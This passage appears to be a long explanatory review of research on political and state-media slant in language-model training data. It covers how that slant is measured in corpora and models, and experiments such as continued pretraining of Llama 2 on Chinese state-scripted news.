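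In English, state media make up between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of each web crawl. Among those pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. This sounds alarming, but the recent part of the rise happened mainly because independent publishers began to block the crawlers. State media as a whole also shrank relative to the rest of the web, from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages. Multiplying the figures gives controlled outlets about 0.14 percent of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18 percent in 2025, which is a small increase. (Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 label to every year, so some of the change over time is uncertain too.)

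Repetition may matter more. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the corpus many times. The 79 million English state-media articles come from 21 million distinct addresses. A developer who trained on all of FineWeb would train on the average article almost four times, without deciding to upsample it.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in languages with little writing online. They supply 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3 percent of Turkmen pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages, but only 1.0 percent of Russian pages and 0.2 percent of Chinese pages, because those two languages have far more text from other sources. A high share doesn't always mean government control. State media supply 6.8 percent of Māori pages, all from independent broadcasters. In Uyghur, 58.5 percent of the state-media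 pages come from outlets labeled as controlled, but the label doesn't identify which government controls them, and since 2025 it has also covered the American agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia.

Training a model on one of these languages alone would come closer than training it on English alone to the one-sided teaching of the Chinese textbooks or Nazi schooling. In practice, a model learns many languages together, and what it learns from English may offset what it learns from Uyghur. Li and colleagues tested whether state media change a model's answers, but they gave the articles to models that were already trained, so their study doesn't show what the same articles do in training.

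### Filtering Russian propaganda out of TildeOpen

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, trained a model for 34 European languages and filtered its Russian training text for state propaganda. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) say they believe nobody had done this before.

Part of the filter was legally required, because the European Union has banned the distribution of several Russian state outlets since March 2022. Bergmanis and colleagues also point to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get them into AI training data than to reach human readers. They cite an audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. But an audit of finished chatbots can't show whether such claims came from training or from a live web search.

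Russian-language text about the war in Ukraine and LGBT rights leans heavily towards the official view, even on ordinary websites and whatever its authors privately think, because the law restricts what they can say. Public opposition to the war can bring up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 tightened the restrictions on speech about LGBT rights. A blocklist of propaganda sites doesn't correct this slant because it leaves ordinary sites in the corpus.

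Bergmanis and colleagues first removed blacklisted sites in every language. They then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics with a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. The method avoids having to tell endorsement from discussion, which classifiers do badly, but it deletes a Russian exile's essay against the war along with the propaganda. The team acknowledges that it may also have lost cultural detail from sources like forums.

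No one knows whether the filter made any difference to the model. Training a second model without it would have cost too much, and the team did not test for political bias, partly because no suitable tests exist for most of the languages involved. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

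## How political leaning is measured in models and in their training text

English has many tests of political bias, unlike most of the languages that TildeOpen covers, but these tests often give conflicting results for the same model. This makes it hard to tell whether new training text has changed a model's political leaning, because asking the questions differently can also change its answers.

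### Questionnaires and forced choice

The simplest method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. The best known is the Political Compass, whose 62 statements place a respondent on an economic axis and a social one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports on eight open-weight models in 14 languages and concludes that running the test once is an unreliable way to measure a model's position. Only 18 statements count toward the economic axis, so a few changed answers shift that score a lot. The language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format each added variation for most models.

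Political leaning is especially difficult to compare across languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the official translations of the Political Compass may not be equivalent. If a model scores differently in Spanish and English, the cause could be the model, the translation or both.

Another objection is that questionnaires force a choice. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models may answer differently when they can write freely, according to *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025). People also tend to discuss politics with a chatbot in open-ended conversation, so they may never see the answer a model gives when forced to choose.

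In the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Convovo, a research studio, told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to hedge. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, picked the Republican in 92 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and not ChatGPT itself. In the same weeks, for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 people ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, two recommended a candidate outright. The 97 percent figure shows which party GPT-6.1 Sol picks when it has to choose, but it is a poor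 guide to what users read.

Questionnaires also test principles more than decisions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 75 questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice site, then had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. The left-of-centre answers on the questionnaire did not predict the votes. Two models voted No on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike, which looks more like a bias toward the status quo than a political lean. The result resembles the gap between people's opinions and actions, although the models' votes were also only answers to test questions.

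### Many wordings and free writing

One remedy for unstable answers is to ask the same question in many ways and average the answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues do this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They used 239 statements from voting-advice sites in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. Each statement has six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and one with the opposite meaning. The team combined these with 12 instructions and collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agrees with everything gives contradictory answers to the original and negated versions, which pulls its score towards zero.

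The statements cover eight policy issues, such as environmental protection and migration. For model m and issue p, the score is

stance(p, m) = (1 / |J_p|) × Σ_j a(p, j) × r(m, j)

J_p is the set of statements j that bear on the issue and that the model answered, and |J_p| is their number. The model's response r(m, j) runs from −1 for steady disagreement to 1 for steady agreement. The sign a(p, j) is 1 if agreeing with the statement favours the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes the policy. A score near 1 or −1 means a consistent position. A score near zero is ambiguous, because the model's answers might vary between agreement and disagreement on every statement, or they might steadily favour the policy on half the statements and steadily oppose it on the rest.

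Free writing is closer to how people ordinarily use models. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. They classified about 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that only Grok stood out, mainly on migration, crime and gender. The political middle differs between Sweden and the United States, so the same texts might look left-wing to an American reader.

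*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) measures political leaning by word choice instead. It describes asking models for policy recommendations and calculating whether their vocabulary is closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. This method can detect a slant in texts that never state an opinion, but a model might use a party's terms only because they are the common ones.

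None of these methods works well on base models, which often fail to answer the question at all. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) avoids questions and measures how well a model predicts the parties' own texts. Perplexity is the standard measure of this:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1)))

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The study found that the differences between parties come from pretraining and that instruction training hardly changes them. But low perplexity may mean only that the model imitates the party well, or that the party writes in a conventional style.

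### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests in late 2025 that use realistic requests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 (unbiased) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little or no bias. Charged questions produced more, and the effect was larger for liberal questions than for conservative ones.

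OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, though, so the figure could be this low even if a sizable share of the political answers were biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Republican health policy and one for an essay defending a Democratic one. A grader checks whether the model helped equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Claude ran with Anthropic's system prompt (text that precedes every conversation), which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges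 that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. Prompting also mattered in a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, where users saw a left-leaning slant in several popular models, but a small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers in Anthropic's test and was also one of the models tested. Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

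Even-handedness is also different from stance. A model that argues both sides equally well on request would get a perfect score, whatever it said when a user asked for its own view. In terms of the persona formula, the test compares how well the model plays two kinds of speaker, but shows little about which one it would play without a cue.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's procedure outside English, covering 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. It also adds its own measure, for which each model writes a case for a proposal, a case against it and a neutral text on every topic in every language. A simple classifier learns to separate the two cases by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), and the position of the neutral text between them is the model's "neutral point". Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in neutral points,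 and the choice of model for only 12 percent. Since the models share the pattern, a common cause is likely. It could be the political balance of the text available in each language or a quirk in how embeddings represent different languages.

### Answers that follow the user's framing

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) showed that some of the variation between wordings, which averaging treats as noise, is systematic. The study tested ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, with baseline questions taken from national election surveys. One experiment changed only the politically loaded words, so that a question about "undocumented migrants" became one about "illegal immigrants". Another added a premise to the question, such as pressure on public services or a contribution to economic growth. A third left the question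 unchanged and put a short biography of the user before it.

The answers moved towards the side the question suggested. On a five-point scale, the average gap between answers to opposing versions of a question was 0.74 points for loaded words and 1.14 for premises. Changing the words alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. Among the open-weight models, reversals were more common in multiple choice (24.0 percent) than in free text (9.8 percent). The free-text figure is uncertain, ranging from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on which model judges the answers.

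The result for loaded words is more convincing than the result from the multiple-choice test of premises. In that test, the models rated opposing statements, and a model that tended to agree with whatever it read would have produced the same gap.

Biographies changed the models' answers mainly when they stated the user's politics. The gap between answers to a liberal and to a conservative ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6, while race, gender, age and education made little difference. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of this comparison because only 59 percent of its responses were usable. Its failures to answer were more common when the biography was conservative, and averaging the remaining answers would miss this kind of slant.

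The effect in real accounts seems to be much smaller. Participants in the Algorithms+Elections Project asked ChatGPT the same questions with its memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The figures are preliminary, and ChatGPT may have had little information about many participants' politics, whereas the biographies stated them explicitly.

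This mimicry has at least two plausible explanations. People who write "illegal immigrants" tend to hold certain views, and a model trained on their text may express similar views when a prompt uses that phrase. Or post-training may reward answers that please the user. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, researchers studying training text need to question every model with the same balanced set of wordings, because new text could make a model follow its users more closely without changing its average stance.

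### Left- and right-leaning text in six training sets

Linking a model's stance to its training text requires measuring the text too. Ceron and colleagues chose three models whose pretraining corpora don't overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and the older research model Pythia. They drew random samples of English documents, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two open-weight language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which included everything that wasn't political. The labels follow American party lines, so "death tax" counts as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one.

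| Training set | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
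| Preferred and rejected answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

On average, 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 2.5 percent of the post-training documents had a political leaning. That is roughly a hundred times the share of extremist and hateful documents that the audit of the earlier Dolma found.

The real imbalance may be larger than the table shows. On 2,923 American news articles labelled by experts, the classifier correctly identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. It labelled most of the articles it missed as neutral. If it made errors at the same rates on web pages, the left-to-right ratio for Dolma 3 would rise from 1.77 to about 2.3.

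The share of political text is less certain. About 60 percent of the test articles were partisan, but about 94 percent of Dolma 3 is neutral, so even a low rate of false positives could distort the estimate. If the classifier labelled 2 percent of neutral documents as partisan, those errors would make up nearly a third of the partisan text it reported. It mislabelled 14 percent of neutral articles in the test, although political news is much harder to classify than a recipe.

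As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09 percent of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20 percent. They call this check classifier-free, but they counted only documents that their classifier had already marked as partisan, and 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning. The count supports the finding that Dolma 3 contains more left-leaning than right-leaning text, but it is little help in estimating how much more.

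Left-leaning documents focus on minority rights, housing and renewable energy, while right-leaning ones focus on taxation, gun laws and Christianity. Common topics in the post-training data include stereotypes, discrimination and respectful language, so an assistant's polite refusal to mock a minority might count as left-leaning. This could explain part of the ratio of 6.29.

A single left-to-right ratio hides differences between issues, so the team also gave each corpus a stance score for each of the eight policy issues:

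corpus stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In the Pile, for example, 611 documents supported free-market policies and 1,680 opposed them, for a score of −0.47. On restrictive migration policy the score was −0.07, close to an even split. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), a study of 15 topics in the C4 web corpus, also found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. The two studies use different corpora, topics and labels, so they may not really disagree about economics. Still, how far a corpus leans seems to depend a good deal on which issues are counted.

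### Comparing corpora with models

Ceron and colleagues then correlated each model's eight stance scores with those of its training data. The average correlation over seven pairs of model and training set was 0.88. There are several reasons to be cautious about treating this high correlation as strong evidence that models take their politics from their training text.

Five of the seven pairs are versions of Olmo 3, so there are only three independent models. Each correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only eight issues. For Falcon 2, the correlation was 0.88, with a 95 percent interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers.

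The scoring itself produces a high correlation. Support is the left-wing position on four of the issues, such as environmental protection, and the right-wing position on the other four, such as restricting migration. Any corpus or model that leans left throughout will therefore have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the others. If the strength of the lean varied at random between 0 and 1 from issue to issue, with no connection between corpus and model, the covariance would be 1/4 and each variance 1/3, so the correlation would still be about 0.75. Most of the 0.88 could therefore reflect only that both lean left. Law and order is better evidence of a match on particular issues, since it has the weakest stance in both the training text and the models' answers.

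The pretraining corpora's stance scores also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model that resembles its own corpus will resemble the others almost as much. GPT-5.4 mini labelled the stance of the documents, and if it shares a political lean with other language models, its labels may be biased in that direction, which could make the corpora look more like the models than they are. The labels matched human ones fairly well, but least well on law and order.

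Public opinion may shape both the training text and the assistant's answers. If most people favour environmental protection, web pages will tend to favour it, and so will the people who write and rate an assistant's answers. Xu and colleagues tested this possibility with 32 US Supreme Court cases, using an American survey that had asked at least 1,500 people about each ruling. For example, 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats agreed with the Court's ruling that states could not ban religious gatherings during the pandemic.

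For each court case, Xu and colleagues searched Dolma and four other corpora for documents containing the case's keywords. They used Llama 3 70B to rate how strongly each document supported the ruling, and took the average rating as the corpus's position. They then prompted each of eight models for an opinion on the case 30 times, in six prompt formats. The answers of two OLMo models, which were pretrained on Dolma, correlated with Dolma's positions at 0.63 and 0.57. Neither model's answers correlated significantly with the opinions of the surveyed public.

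Xu and colleagues used the Williams test to check whether the gap between two correlations could be due to chance. The same model's answers enter both correlations, so the usual test, which assumes separate data, was unsuitable. The Williams test allows for how closely the corpus and the public agree with each other. The OLMo models were significantly closer to Dolma than to the public. For Llama 3 70B, the correlations with RedPajama, an open corpus that stands in for the model's undisclosed training data, and with Democratic respondents were 0.53 and 0.48, which were not significantly different.

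This is good evidence that public opinion is not the whole explanation, and 32 cases are a better basis than eight issues. But the people who write on the web are not a random sample of the public, and their views might also reach a model through post-training. GPT-4o was also closer to Dolma than to the public, although OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. So resembling Dolma does not prove that a model got its views from Dolma. Ceron and colleagues likewise say that their own result does not show that altering the data would shift the model's political leaning.

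### What post-training adds

Most of the evidence suggests that the political lean is present before post-training starts. Olmo 3's base model leaned the same way on policy issues as the finished assistant, though less consistently. The example conversations used in post-training contained significantly stronger positions than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues, but the correlation between data and model rose only from 0.91 to 0.96.

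Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data. This is weak evidence, because one of the two post-training sets had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the other for only 10. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), however, found that base models leaned further right and moved left after fine-tuning, as *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) notes.

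Fulay and colleagues looked for the cause in reward models. A reward model scores possible answers, and post-training adjusts the assistant to produce answers that score well. They gave three published reward models 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was largest for the largest model, although the three also differed in their training data.

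The reward models' preference for left-leaning statements might simply come from the people whose preferences they had learned. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained 12 new models only to tell true statements from false ones, on material such as science questions and everyday facts, after removing anything political. Eleven of the 12 still preferred the left-leaning statements. The lean was strongest on labour unions. The models also leaned left on climate change, where it is easier to argue that the facts favour the left. On taxes and the death penalty, they preferred the right-leaning statements.

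Differences in style between true and false statements don't explain most of the reward models' political lean. A simple model that counts three-word sequences, trained on the same facts, showed no clear match with that lean on three of the four datasets. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive. Pretraining is another possible cause. All 12 reward models started from Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, where left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 2.55 to 1. If pretraining is the source, a corpus can influence an assistant both through its base model and through the reward model that scores its answers.

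Developers can also train a model not to lean politically. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that don't identify it as liberal or conservative, and has used traits of this kind in training since early 2024. An assistant trained this way can score well on even-handedness even if its base model leans heavily to one side.

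## Adding state-scripted news to a model's training

To find out whether political text causes a model's lean, researchers have to change the text and measure the model again. Continuing to pretrain an existing model takes less compute than training a new one for every version of the text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used this method on RoBERTa and GPT-2, which were small models even then, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They assembled six bodies of text of about equal size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums. They first removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful, so the experiment tested partisanship more than tone.

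They then placed each model on the Political Compass, whose two axes run from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so its score came from the probability it gave to words such as "agree" or "oppose" after each statement. Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. Most shifts were much smaller. On that axis, RoBERTa moved by an average of 1.60 points after Reddit posts and 0.64 after news, which are small changes for such an unstable test. Training on more text, or repeating the same text more times, did not move the model towards the extremes.

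Feng and colleagues also trained the altered versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The versions trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hatred of white people. The differences were two percentage points at most, but they suggest that partisan text can affect a model's performance on tasks like this as well as its answers to a questionnaire.

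These were ordinary news outlets and forums. In one of the six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with news that a government had written.

### Official wording on the Chinese web

China's central government sends newspapers scripts to print. Waight and colleagues took 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They call the combined set "state-coordinated media". They searched for the same wording in 189 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, an open training corpus made from web crawls.

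The search compared documents by their five-word sequences. If sequence i occurs a_i times in one document and b_i times in another, their cosine similarity is

similarity = Σ_i a_i b_i / (√(Σ_i a_i²) × √(Σ_i b_i²))

The similarity score is 1 when two documents contain the same sequences in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The team counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

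By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this compares official wording on any website with pages from a single website. When they also searched for Wikipedia's wording on any website, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

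Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared passages with an official article rather than reprinting all of it, and some may have quoted it to criticise it. The 1.64 percent therefore measures how far official wording has spread, and a blocklist of state outlets would miss most of the matching documents.

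OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the team tested whether the companies' models could recite state-coordinated media. They selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of that media and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. Each model received the first ten words of a phrase and had to complete it. A phrase counted as memorized if turning the model's continuation into the real one required changing less than 40 percent of the characters. The five models, all from 2024 or earlier, had memorized between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

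These percentages don't estimate how much state media the models have memorized overall, because the team chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorize. But the comparison is demanding, because the published examples of ordinary phrases are copyright notices and disclaimers, which many websites repeat word for word. The models had memorized Communist Party slogans at least as well.

### Scripted news, unscripted news and general web text

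For the training experiment, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. They trained three copies of it on different kinds of Chinese text: one on scripted news, one on articles that state-controlled newspapers had written themselves, and one on general web text of similar length. They matched each newspaper-written article to a scripted one by topic, year and length, and removed anything resembling state-coordinated media from the web text.

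| Further training | What the text has in common with scripted news | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes, power lies with the central government |
| General web text | Language and length | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | Language, length, year, broad topic and state control | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | | No, China is a democracy |

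Comparing the web-text model with the original shows the effect of more Chinese text alone. Comparing the unscripted-news model with the web-text model shows the added effect of newspapers under state control. The difference between the two news models comes closest to isolating the effect of the government's own scripts.

The team trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They then gave every saved version and the original model the same short post-training on about 6,700 instructions and answers, nearly all in English.

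GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's answers, and chose whichever was more favourable to the country. If training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the new version's answer about half the time. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, it chose the new version's answer almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted news and general web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The model trained on web text, for example, called Chinese local elections fair and just and described China as a multi-party system. Part of the effect of scripted news therefore comes just from training on Chinese text.

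The 80 percent figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer phrase counts the same as a complete reversal. When GPT-4o instead rated whether each answer was positive on its own, scripted news again had the largest effect. Sampling error on 144 questions is about seven percentage points either way, and the true uncertainty is greater because the questions are variations on 19 templates.

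The comparison between scripted and unscripted news matched articles by broad topics such as local politics, so the scripted articles may have mentioned national leaders more often or praised the government more. The experiment shows that scripts have an extra effect, but not whether their subject, opinions or wording produces it.

### Other languages and other countries

The effect was strongest for questions in simplified Chinese, the script of the training text. It was weaker in traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, in that order, which is also the order of how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. English answers shifted a little too. Vietnamese, which has borrowed much of its vocabulary from Chinese but uses the Latin alphabet, showed less spillover than traditional Chinese or Japanese. This suggests that shared tokens matter more than related words.

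In the persona formula, the language of a question is part of the context c. Scripted news raised the probability of a pro-government speaker after a neutral question in Chinese, but raised it much less after the same question in English. The model's default answers changed, but the change depended on a cue, so a test in English alone would have missed most of it.

Answers about Russia, North Korea, Germany, Britain and the United States changed much less than answers about China. This supports the prediction based on the Chinese textbooks that changes stay close to the subject of the text. But all the questions concerned countries, governments and leaders, so the experiment can't show whether the model also changed in nonpolitical ways.

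Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model. They reached the same conclusions about the effect of scripted news and its spread to other languages, so the results aren't peculiar to Llama 2.

### Little Chinese, and all of it late

Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese text before the experiment. This made it a good starting point in one respect, because its training data almost certainly included hardly any state-coordinated media. But it also had little other Chinese training text to offset the new articles, so a model already trained on millions of Chinese web pages might have changed less.

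The post-training probably also made the effect look larger. When the team translated the instructions and answers into Chinese and repeated the experiment, the difference between the original model and the further-trained ones shrank. Commercial assistants go through far more post-training, in many languages.

Another problem is that the scripted articles came at the end of training, with only the short post-training after them. In a full pretraining run, they would be scattered among the other text. Models are more likely to memorize what they see late, and later training partly overwrites earlier training.

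One of the journal's reviewers objected that the result was unsurprising because the model had trained on almost nothing but propaganda, whereas real corpora mix it with neutral and even hostile text. Waight and colleagues replied that official wording makes up a large share of Chinese text about leaders and institutions, and that they had also tested unscripted news and web text. The reviewer's argument is stronger. Even on the most heavily affected subject, 76 percent of the documents did not match any official article, while the model in the experiment trained only on scripted news. The unscripted news and web text went to other copies of the model, so they did not dilute the scripted news.

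The experiment also can't show whether the share or the amount of such text matters, because the share stayed at 100 percent throughout. Testing this would require varying how much scripted news goes into a mixture and training a model on each version. Waight and colleagues agree that this would be the ideal experiment but say it costs too much for large models. They fairly describe their own experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

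### Commercial models in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from official Chinese text, they should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers. Nine research assistants then compared the answers without knowing the original language of each. When the question was about China, they chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

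With a language model as the judge, the figures ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus, the larger of the two. GPT-4o also showed a bigger gap than GPT-3.5. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The team repeated the test with 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked in ChatGPT conversations and on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The Chinese answers were again more favourable.

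These audits establish that the gap exists and that ordinary users could encounter it, but not that state-coordinated media caused it. Chinese people whose writing isn't scripted by the state may also be more positive about their government than people who write in English, and censorship removes much of the criticism before a crawler can collect it. A model may also adjust its answers to the likely views of someone who writes in Chinese, as models do when a question contains loaded words.

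The team also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer. On questions about China, DeepSeek-R1 gave the more favourable answer 99 percent of the time, in English as well as Chinese. A government seems able to influence models built under its jurisdiction far more than it can influence foreign models through text on the open web, although DeepSeek's training text probably also differed from GPT-4o's.

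### Press freedom in 37 countries

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its main language. One country's media therefore probably dominate a model's training data in that language. They asked two GPT and two Claude models roughly 134 questions about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the local language and in English.

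The less free a country's press, the more often the models' answers were more favourable in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were similar, or the local one was slightly more critical. The pattern remained when the team compared the answers with Spanish ones instead of English, and when it used several other measures of media freedom. It largely disappeared when the team asked about the United States instead of the speakers' own country, so the models aren't simply more positive about everything in these languages. The differences between countries were much smaller for questions about named leaders.

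This is a correlation, and only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom. Those ten include India, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, which differ from Sweden or Denmark in wealth and much else besides their media. The comparison also can't separate the effect of state media from the effect of lacking other sources. Turkmenistan, for example, is in the lowest category, so a model may have little independent writing in Turkmen about the government to learn from.

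All of these audits used models that are now several generations old. For the article's companion website, the team repeated the memorization test, the Chinese-English comparison and the country comparison on models that were current in spring 2026. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, press freedom had a very strong negative correlation (−0.89) with pro-government answers. Of nine current models ranked, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

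The newer models had memorized far more of the official phrases. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the website, notes that this fits earlier findings that larger models memorize more of their training data. The increase isn't evidence that developers now train on more state media. The rerun did not include the training experiment, so the only direct evidence of cause and effect still comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

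### Why the effect is larger than in people

In experiments on people, a single exposure to heated or extremist media shifted radical attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, if at all. To compare this with the model's result, one can convert it into a win rate. If attitudes follow a bell curve and exposure shifts them by d standard deviations, a random exposed person will hold stronger views than a random unexposed one with probability

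P = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.08, P is 52 percent. For a shift of 0.2, at the upper end of the usual range for the Chinese textbooks, it is 56 percent. The model's 80 percent looks enormous by comparison.

Much of that difference comes from the measure. A single model's answers to the same question tend to vary much less than people's opinions do, so a model that has shifted only slightly can win most comparisons with the original.

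The amount of exposure also differs. The team first measured the model after it had trained on up to 3.3 million tokens, about as much as twenty books, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of brief exposure. The Chinese textbooks are a closer parallel, and they moved students' views in the same direction. But the students also had families, foreign websites and their own experience of officials, whereas Llama 2 had learned almost nothing else in Chinese. This may explain much of the remaining gap.

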